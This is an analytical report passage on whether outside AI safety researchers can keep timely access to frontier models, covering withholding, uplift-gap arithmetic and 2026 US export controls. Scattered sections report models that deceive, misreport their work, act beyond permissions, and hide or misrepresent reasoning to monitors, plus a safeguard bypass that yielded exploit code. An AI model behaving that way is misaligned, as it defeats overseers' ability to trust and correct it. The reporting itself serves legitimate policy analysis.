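Nardo wrote that Mythos-level models would probably reach the public within weeks but might be the last generation to be widely deployed. When others questioned this, Nardo put the chance at "Maybe 10%?" and said "widely deployed" means nearly anyone can buy tokens. The suggested test was whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, could use Claude 6. A special arrangement between Anthropic and a drug company would not count. Much of Nardo's reasoning was that the US government was making releases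 harder.

One participant was "very surprised" by the idea and asked how the companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Another suggested that they could keep improving the models already on sale through further training and distillation, while no longer selling the largest model from the latest training run. Nardo added that revenue might keep growing as more businesses adopted Mythos-level models, and that a company could win over investors with private demonstrations, get money from the government, or sell something other than tokens.

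Many businesses have barely begun to use the models they can already buy, so sales could grow for some time without a new one. That demand also reduces the benefit of a release, because the company gains only the difference between what customers pay for the new model and what they would have paid for the old one. Relying on existing models works only while rivals also hold back new ones, for the reason Ball gives. Private demonstrations have become less practical for Anthropic since it listed on Nasdaq, because securities rules restrict what a public company can show to some investors but not others.

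Releases since July have gone against the 10% outcome. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to paying ChatGPT users and API customers in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The question is still open for Anthropic. Infobae mentions a Claude Fable 5.2, but the name suggests an update to Fable 5 rather than the Claude 6 in Nardo's test. These releases are also weak evidence about whether 10% was a good estimate, because someone who had put the chance at 2% or 30% would also have expected further sales.

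Nardo also made the stronger prediction that developers will more likely than not keep superhuman AI researchers off general sale until they have built superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is an early test of the reasoning behind this prediction. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, which the company compares to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. OpenAI could have kept the model for its own researchers, but it sold it for less than the previous Astra. However, an assistant engineer is far short of a superhuman researcher, and OpenAI may have stronger research models that it does not sell.

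### Smaller models and chosen partners

A developer can also keep its largest model internal and sell a smaller one, which may be distilled (trained on the larger model's outputs). The smaller model is cheaper to serve and still earns revenue, and rivals who copy it get less than they would from the original. OpenAI did something similar with its 6.1 models, though apparently for safety reasons. It shelved the larger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but seems to have sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, since Exame compares its price with that of GPT-6.2 Sol.

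If developers stop selling their best models, the harm to outside researchers will depend on how much better those models are than the ones still for sale. In one coding test OpenAI published, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came close to GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. A researcher limited to Sol would lose little on that kind of work. But the test covers only software projects, and Sol might fall much further behind on open-ended research.

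A company might instead sell specialised products built on a model that customers never use directly. Business Today, summarising the Axios report of 24 November, describes a proposal to offer access through business, scientific and mathematical applications while keeping the full capabilities internal. A mathematician might get most of what she needed from such a product, but someone building a monitor to catch deceptive AI agents probably wouldn't, since no developer has much commercial reason to serve such a small market.

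Project Glasswing is the clearest example of a release to chosen partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, which brought the total to roughly 200.

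Anthropic chose its partners because their software is important. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Most safety researchers don't maintain software of that kind. A group that studies deception in AI models may have important results, but hospitals and banks would keep running if hackers broke into its code.

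The list is also evidence against some other explanations. Nonprofits were eligible, since the Linux Foundation was a launch partner and some of the organisations added in June were nonprofits that maintain widely used code. Google was a partner even though it develops Gemini, so being a competitor did not rule an organisation out either. Nardo expected security to be the main obstacle to access and admits that this was wrong, which is a reason to be careful about predicting what the next programme will require.

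A participant in the discussion of Nardo's post thought it "quite achievable" to include safety researchers in later versions of Glasswing. With about 200 organisations already in the programme, adding ten or twenty small research groups would take few extra chips. But Anthropic would have to add a second purpose to a programme built around defending software, and it has little commercial reason to do so, since a three-person nonprofit is a less valuable customer than a large bank or security firm. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that selective access lets the two companies make money from dangerous hacking abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

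### The models held back in autumn 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

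Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent against keeping it within its permissions. Customers who give an AI long tasks want it to persist without exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work. The decision to shelve the model therefore fits ordinary commercial caution as well as concern for public safety. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI wanted to save the chips for research.

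The decision also hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news, at most seven weeks later than the planned release of 6.1. The replacement had some similar faults. OpenAI acknowledged that in two tests the 6.2 models more often failed to report obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. It added instructions to Codex to reduce the problem and released the models anyway.

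Companies have kept other models internal while publishing their results. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of mathematical proofs, and that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. Outside mathematicians can check such proofs, but they can't give the models problems of their own. Publishing results also lets a company impress investors without selling the model, so it has less reason to sell. But investors eventually need to see revenue, which proofs in pure mathematics don't bring in.

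Mills' sources say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. The models have become hard to control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff and outside researchers have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models, so it is difficult to judge how much more powerful they are. Neither company has said that it will stop releasing frontier models.

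An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be unsafe even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

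Anthropic's point weakens one commercial reason for withholding models. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which caused a public scandal for OpenAI even though no customer was involved. A developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use therefore avoids only part of F in the earlier sum. If the model is too unreliable to run safely even inside the company, the prudent choice is to restrict employees' use too, which widens the access gap less than letting them carry on as usual.

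The employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profits over safety and release too much. These employees know more than outsiders do about the models and the people in charge, and financial pressure gives them some reason for that fear. On the day the report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time in early trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. No evidence links the fall to the report, but a company whose share price is falling will find it harder to tell investors that it won't sell its best model.

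## When does a delay of a few months matter?

A delay of a few months matters more when uplift is growing quickly. An outside safety researcher who gets each new model three months late loses very little if it is only slightly better than the last. But if insiders' uplift doubles in those three months, they will do the same work twice as fast as she does.

### From a lag to an uplift gap

Let U(t) be the uplift insiders get from their best model at time t. If outsiders get each model d months later, their uplift at time T is the uplift insiders had d months earlier, so:

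uplift gap at time T = U(T) / U(T − d)

The formula assumes that outsiders do comparable work and eventually get the same model, so it does not cover models that developers never sell.

If uplift doubles every D months and outsiders get access d months after insiders, the gap between their uplifts is a factor of 2^(d/D), which stays the same as uplift grows. For example, if insiders work 4 times as fast and outsiders 3 times as fast, the gap is 1.33x, and it is still 1.33x when those figures reach 40 and 30. To keep the gap below Nardo's threshold of 1.2x, the lag must be shorter than D × log₂(1.2), or about 0.26 of the doubling time.

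| Uplift doubles every | Longest lag that keeps the gap below 1.2x | Gap from a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.2 months | 1.19x |
| 6 months | 1.6 months | 1.41x |
| 4 months | 1.1 months | 1.68x |
| 2 months | 0.5 months | 2.83x |

The gap widens if the growth rate rises. With a three-month lag, outsiders miss the latest three months of growth. Each month they gain the oldest of those months and miss a new one, so they fall further behind, in relative terms, whenever growth was faster in the new month than in the old one. The gap narrows when growth slows, and if insiders' uplift stops growing for longer than the lag, outsiders catch up and the gap returns to 1x.

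When uplift is low, the length of the delay does not affect the test. A researcher can always work without a model, so her uplift need not fall below 1x. If insiders work less than 1.2 times as fast with their models as without them, an outsider with no model is within the threshold.

### Nardo's figures for 2028 and 2029

Nardo expects the growth rate to rise, and illustrates the result with figures from the AI Futures model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, built this simulation to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. TED-AI would match or beat leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

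Nardo's table gives insiders' uplift in software research and development at each milestone, followed by the uplift from models three and six months older. Each gap below is the first figure divided by one of the other two.

| Date and milestone | Insiders' uplift | Uplift three months behind | Gap | Uplift six months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, Automated Coder | 2.8x | 2x (Nardo's guess) | 1.4x | 1.5x (Nardo's guess) | 1.9x |
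| February 2029, TED-AI | 84x | 9x | 9x | 3.3x | 25x |
| May 2029, ASI | 1700x | 84x | 20x | 9x | 189x |

The lagged figures are levels of uplift, not gaps. With a three-month lag, outsiders in May 2029 have the 84x uplift that insiders had in February. Insiders have 1700x by May, so the gap is 1700 divided by 84, or about 20x. Nardo also describes a gap that grows from 2x to 60x, for public models that trail by three to six months. A lag of four and a half months would give a gap of about 60x in May 2029 if uplift grew at a steady rate between the dates in the table.

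These gaps are so large because uplift in this scenario doubles about every three weeks between February and May 2029. At that pace, outsiders would have to get each model within a week of insiders to keep the gap below 1.2x.

### How typical is that scenario?

Nardo's path takes eleven months from Automated Coder to ASI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, got a 26% chance with his own settings that this transition would take less than a year. He raised this to 30% after considering factors outside the model, such as AI that speeds up chip design and production.

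How quickly uplift grows depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In Lifland's median case, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. A growing supply of chips can still speed things up, so the median case does not mean that progress stalls. But the steep rise in Nardo's table falls in the faster part of Lifland's range. Kokotajlo assumes that AI's research taste improves more quickly, so the table is probably closer to the middle of his range.

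Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead revised the model in August 2026 to allow for the time developers need to train a new AI model before they can benefit from better algorithms (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This change makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely, which weakens the case for gaps as large as 9x or 20x.

The revision also includes a simpler way to estimate the gap in the next two years. It extrapolates coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, by assuming that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is 2x now, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that uplift reaches 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. That would take about 21 months, until May 2028, which is close to Nardo's date.

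But the gap grows much less than in Nardo's table. With a three-month lag, it is about 1.2x in August 2026 and 1.5x when the Automated Coder arrives. Over the same period, the longest lag that passes the 1.2x test shrinks from 2.9 months to 1.4 months. Uplift's growth rate rises at first because the extra speed starts out small compared with a person's ordinary speed, then levels off once the extra speed makes up nearly all of the total. While this trend lasts, a three-month lag can't produce a gap above 1.52x. The forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential as the Automated Coder approaches, so this limit may not hold for long.

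All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow development, outsiders miss less growth during a given delay.

The predicted dates are also sensitive to modelling assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter in the AI Futures model, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August revision relies less on that parameter, giving most weight to coding uplift and some to revenue and time horizons. All three methods predict similar dates, which the forecasters find mildly encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored their existing views.

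### When only part of the work speeds up

Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap, because models help less with much of what outsiders do. A standard formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a share s of the work speeds up by a factor of u and the rest takes as long as before, then:

total speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

If models can speed up five weeks of a ten-week project in February 2029, an outsider whose model does that part 9 times as fast finishes in about 5.6 weeks, and an insider whose model does it 84 times as fast finishes in about 5.1. The insider's model is about nine times as fast as the outsider's, but the insider finishes the project only 1.1 times as fast, because both researchers spend most of their time on the five weeks of work that models can't speed up. If models could speed up nine of the ten weeks, the outsider would need 2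 weeks and the insider 1.1, so the insider would finish 1.8 times as fast.

The same calculation for all three dates, with a three-month lag, gives these gaps:

| Date | All work speeds up | 99% speeds up | 90% speeds up | 50% speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| February 2029 | 9x | 5.5x | 1.8x | 1.1x |
| May 2029 | 20x | 2.1x | 1.1x | 1.0x |

Between February and May 2029, the gap between insiders and outsiders doubles if all the work speeds up, but shrinks if even 1% of it does not. By May, outsiders have an 84x model, so the work it can speed up already takes them very little time, and an insider's 1700x model would save almost no additional time. In February, outsiders meet the 1.2x test as long as models speed up less than about two thirds of their work.

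The AI Futures model contains a similar effect. At the Automated Coder milestone, coding is 20 times as fast on Kokotajlo's estimate and 32 times as fast in the full model's median case, but Nardo's figure for software research as a whole is 2.8x. The AI Futures Project explains that faster coding helps less and less once a developer runs short of chips for experiments. Nardo's figures already allow for such limits inside a company, so the speed-up on the work models can do may be higher than 84x or 9x.

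The 50% case fits projects that depend heavily on other people or on slow experiments. A policy group may draft a rule in an afternoon and then spend months persuading officials to adopt it. A study of whether chatbots manipulate users needs human participants, and giving the researchers a better model doesn't make participants answer questions any faster. Some technical work fits too, since a researcher who trains a large model has to wait for the training run no matter how quickly she writes the code.

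The 90% case is closer to work done almost entirely in software, with results a computer can check. Examples are building tests for coding agents, searching for attacks that get past a monitor, and writing tools to examine a small model's internal states. Nardo likewise lists auditing models as a high-uplift activity and lobbying as a low-uplift one. Conceptual work is harder to place. A model can take seconds to write an argument about how AI systems might deceive their overseers, but if someone then has to spend a week judging it, most of the project is still slow.

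The main weakness of the calculation is that it assumes AI speeds up the same share of the work for insiders and outsiders. A newer model may do jobs that the older one can't. Suppose insiders' models speed up 99% of the work by 84x, while outsiders' models speed up 90% of it by 9x. Insiders are then about 9x faster overall, roughly the same gap as if both groups' models sped up all of the work. A three-month delay therefore does the most damage when the model outsiders lack can take over a new kind of work, such as choosing which experiments to run. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that carries over to ordinary research, less of the work will stay slow.

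The formula also treats the project's size as fixed, so it leaves out any gain from doing more work in the same time. When code takes little effort to write, an insider might test fifty versions of a monitor instead of two, and finish no sooner but with a much better result.

### Estimates of uplift so far

Current estimates of uplift from AI range from almost nothing to 4x. At the low end, a METR study found that people worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. According to the AI Futures Project, METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR's later survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's staff reported about 4x in a survey for the Mythos Preview system card.

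If the METR study is right, outsiders already have parity by Nardo's test, however long they wait. With Kokotajlo's figure of 2x, the wait of about three and a half months for a public model comparable to Mythos Preview gives a gap of 1.24x, which is above the test's threshold. GPT-6 Astra's known minimum lag of 1.1 months gives a gap of 1.08x, which is below it.

Anthropic's surveys suggest much faster growth. Coding uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x about seven months later, which would mean doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, outsiders could tolerate a lag of only about one month. But the two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median for a group chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Mythos Preview was also unusually strong for its date. After correcting for that,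 the forecasters estimate that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every 3.5 months rather than every two. Employees may also overestimate how much a model helps them, though a constant bias would affect the growth rate less than the level of uplift.

### Why a capability score or time horizon is not an uplift

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. The AI Futures Project puts its growth at about 15 points a year, so outsiders with a three-month lag are almost 4 points behind. Converting that into an uplift gap requires knowing how much faster people work for each extra point.

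*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the effect of a three-month lag. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers. If uplift has risen from 1x to 4x since then, each point raises it by about 9%, and a three-month lag creates a 1.4x gap. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high. If uplift is 2x instead, each point raises it by about 4%, and the gap is just under 1.2x.

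Each point on the index may add more uplift at higher levels, so a steady rise in the index doesn't mean that uplift is growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues note that research productivity rose much more between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Even if the index keeps climbing by 15 points a year, a three-month delay could deprive outsiders of more uplift each year.

Time horizons are even harder to convert into research speed. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon at about four months, but a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't make a researcher work twice as fast. A rise in the horizon from 8 hours to 16 may change almost nothing if her work consists of one-hour jobs that she checks one by one, but it may let her hand over for the first time a 12-hour job that she can't easily split up. A model that succeeds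 only half the time also leaves her to find and repair its failures.

Forecasters also disagree about what time horizon would be long enough to automate all of a company's coding. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the developer of METR's simpler model both prefer to base forecasts on uplift, though there are fewer good measurements of uplift than of time horizon.

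### Is progress accelerating itself?

Gaps as large as Nardo's later figures require a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is giving AI systems a growing share of AI development, and that this is speeding up its work. But its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained 2x acceleration. Both can be true, because research also needs chips, data and time for experiments, which could keep the speedup below 2x.

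Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would become strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up even without more human researchers or chips. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- how fast algorithms have improved, relative to the growth in research effort
- how much each index point adds to research effort
- how many index points better algorithms bring

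They set the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, the one-point gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Their estimate from the staff survey is 9%, and even that is too high, because staff reported how much faster they worked, and labour is only one part of research.

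The calculation is very rough. The estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, and the companies have published almost nothing about how they divide spending among researchers, experiments and AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. That would raise the 15% threshold unless algorithms are improving faster too. But Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each index point has been increasing, so the 9% could be an average, with the recent figure higher.

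In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They did not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck.

The gap for outsiders can still grow if AI falls short of the threshold. Even if AI can't sustain the acceleration alone, uplift can grow faster because each point is worth more or because companies buy more chips. The acceleration may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in work that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics. An outsider who builds software to monitor AI agents would then fall behind much faster than one who studies how a government should respond to them.

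They also describe temporary "growth spurts". Suppose AI gets very good at improving the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can improve by at most a factor of two, after which gains must come from elsewhere. Insiders would pull ahead during the spurt, but if no other improvements followed, outsiders would catch up within the length of the delay.

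## What do government security controls do to outside researchers?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's newest model off the market and then delayed the sale of OpenAI's. Both actions disadvantaged outside safety researchers, although neither was aimed at them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the executive order behind the new policy treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, so the controls count as part of the default conditions for access.

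### From the executive order to the return of Fable 5

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies by their cyber abilities. A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners with officials. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

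The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The figure was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison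 (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded that he lost access at 9:59 pm that evening.

A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards triggered the government's action. They got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI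 models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). If Anthropic and Stamos are right, a researcher can't predict a shutdown from a model's capabilities alone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved each customer individually.

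The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, after about 19 days. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after its preview began. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model first, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the centre's questions.

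Buying from a rival company helped outsiders less than usual in late June, because the same government was restricting both companies. Ordinary customers could not use Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol until 1 July. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available, so most work could continue, but any study of Fable 5 had to stop. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique and also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A researcher who started an experiment on 10 June and finished it in July would have tested two slightly different systems.

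### Passports and power grids

Under the directive, access depended on nationality. A Canadian at an American safety nonprofit could not use Fable 5, no matter how careful her security was or how important her work. An American hobbyist in Paris could have used it if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. The rule applied to lab staff and outside researchers alike, so it barred a British engineer at Anthropic but not an American at METR. Anthropic didn't say in either of its two statements whether its American staff kept using the models internally.

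The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and which internal tools send requests to a controlled model. Letting a foreign colleague use such a tool, even indirectly, can count as an export. A bank has lawyers to handle this, but a three-person nonprofit with one foreign member might have to stop using the model or divide its work by nationality. A university lab with many foreign students would find that even harder.

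The June ban was disruptive partly because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. If developers learn to verify nationality, they can comply with the next directive by cutting off only foreigners. American researchers would be better off than they were in June, but foreign researchers could be shut out for longer, because the company would still have its American revenue and so less reason to fight the directive.

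Controls that worked through lists of approved customers favoured critical infrastructure. Under the executive order, early access for trusted partners is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital therefore has a route to a restricted model that a group studying deception in AI lacks. The order's section on frontier models mentions researchers only once, as people agencies may share their own assessments with.

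Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because its users defended networks. Anthropic had similarly chosen its Glasswing partners for the software they maintained. OpenAI had not named its roughly 20 approved customers when the preview began, so outsiders could not check whether any of them did safety research. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or a process.

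Nardo admits having wrongly expected security to be the main obstacle. The mistake matters here because a nonprofit can improve its security by hiring a security engineer, locking down its computers and keeping visitors out of the office. Those steps would not have changed a researcher's nationality or the kind of organization that employed her.

Outside researchers could still have to meet security requirements to get access later. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A clearance does test whether someone can keep secrets, but the US government generally grants clearances only to citizens, so most non-citizens still couldn't apply.

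### Britain's testers are shut out, then let back in

The controls also applied to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, which publishes results that researchers without early access rely on. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American bodies did get access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that the institute spoke daily to its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested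 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

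That account is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's letter. OpenAI launched Astra only two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, and the institute had tested Astra beforehand. The reported policy concerned who tests first, so American officials may have finished testing Astra sooner. Anthropic may also have made its own decision about Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

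The institute could still use Opus 5.5 as a customer once the model went on public sale on 22 September. If it had missed the pre-release stage, it would have lost the chance to find problems before launch, and perhaps access to a version without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so the institute could not use it as a customer.

The exclusion was short. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

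The institute has had substantial access since then. TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says OpenAI confirmed that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in November. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the testers' version had its safeguards disabled.

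Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he said a summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Under this report's definition of "by default", the default includes the institute's exclusion but not its return, because a government campaigned for the return. A small American nonprofit has no minister to campaign for its access. Even the institute's position is insecure, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

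US government testing would be a poor substitute for direct access to the models for outside researchers, who would have to rely on published results. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, puts the US testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre has no permanent head, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

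### Why the June controls ended quickly

Both companies objected publicly. Anthropic argued that a standard strict enough to recall Fable 5 would halt new releases across the industry. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government's process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI did not list safety researchers, but they benefited when general sales resumed.

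The companies had money at stake. By the earlier calculation of what a delay costs, Anthropic lost about 18% of Fable 5's high-margin income because the model was off sale for 19 days. The true loss was probably smaller, because some customers would have switched to Opus 4.8. The government also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and they can't easily do that with their best products off the market.

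Commercial pressure did less to restore access to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use even before the restrictions. On 9 July, more than a week after Fable 5 returned worldwide, Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, and Mythos 5.1 was unavailable abroad when it launched in September. Mythos is more dangerous than Fable, which could also explain the difference. But the versions with the fewest safeguards, which some safety researchers need most, have few paying customers, so a company loses less revenue when a government restricts them.

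Anthropic also made concessions, promising government testers earlier access to its strongest models, help from its technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. It offered outside researchers nothing comparable, though it invited them to submit ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

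To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. The scale would score each method on how much new ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on new ability. The government doesn't have to follow the scale, but having one might make another sudden shutdown less likely.

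### Has vetting become a fixed delay?

Government review now looks routine, but its length doesn't look fixed. The official who spoke to Politico described a policy that applied to every frontier model. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. However, the order disclaims any power to require approval.

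GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with a clear delay, having gone on general release 13 days after its preview. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra have all gone on general sale since, but their release dates don't show how long officials had each model, because a review that ends before the announcement leaves no visible gap. The written rules haven't helped much either, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

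The uplift formula gives a rough idea of how much the review's length matters. The table covers the case where insiders use the model throughout the review and the review delays outsiders by its full length.

| Delay from government review | Gap if uplift doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
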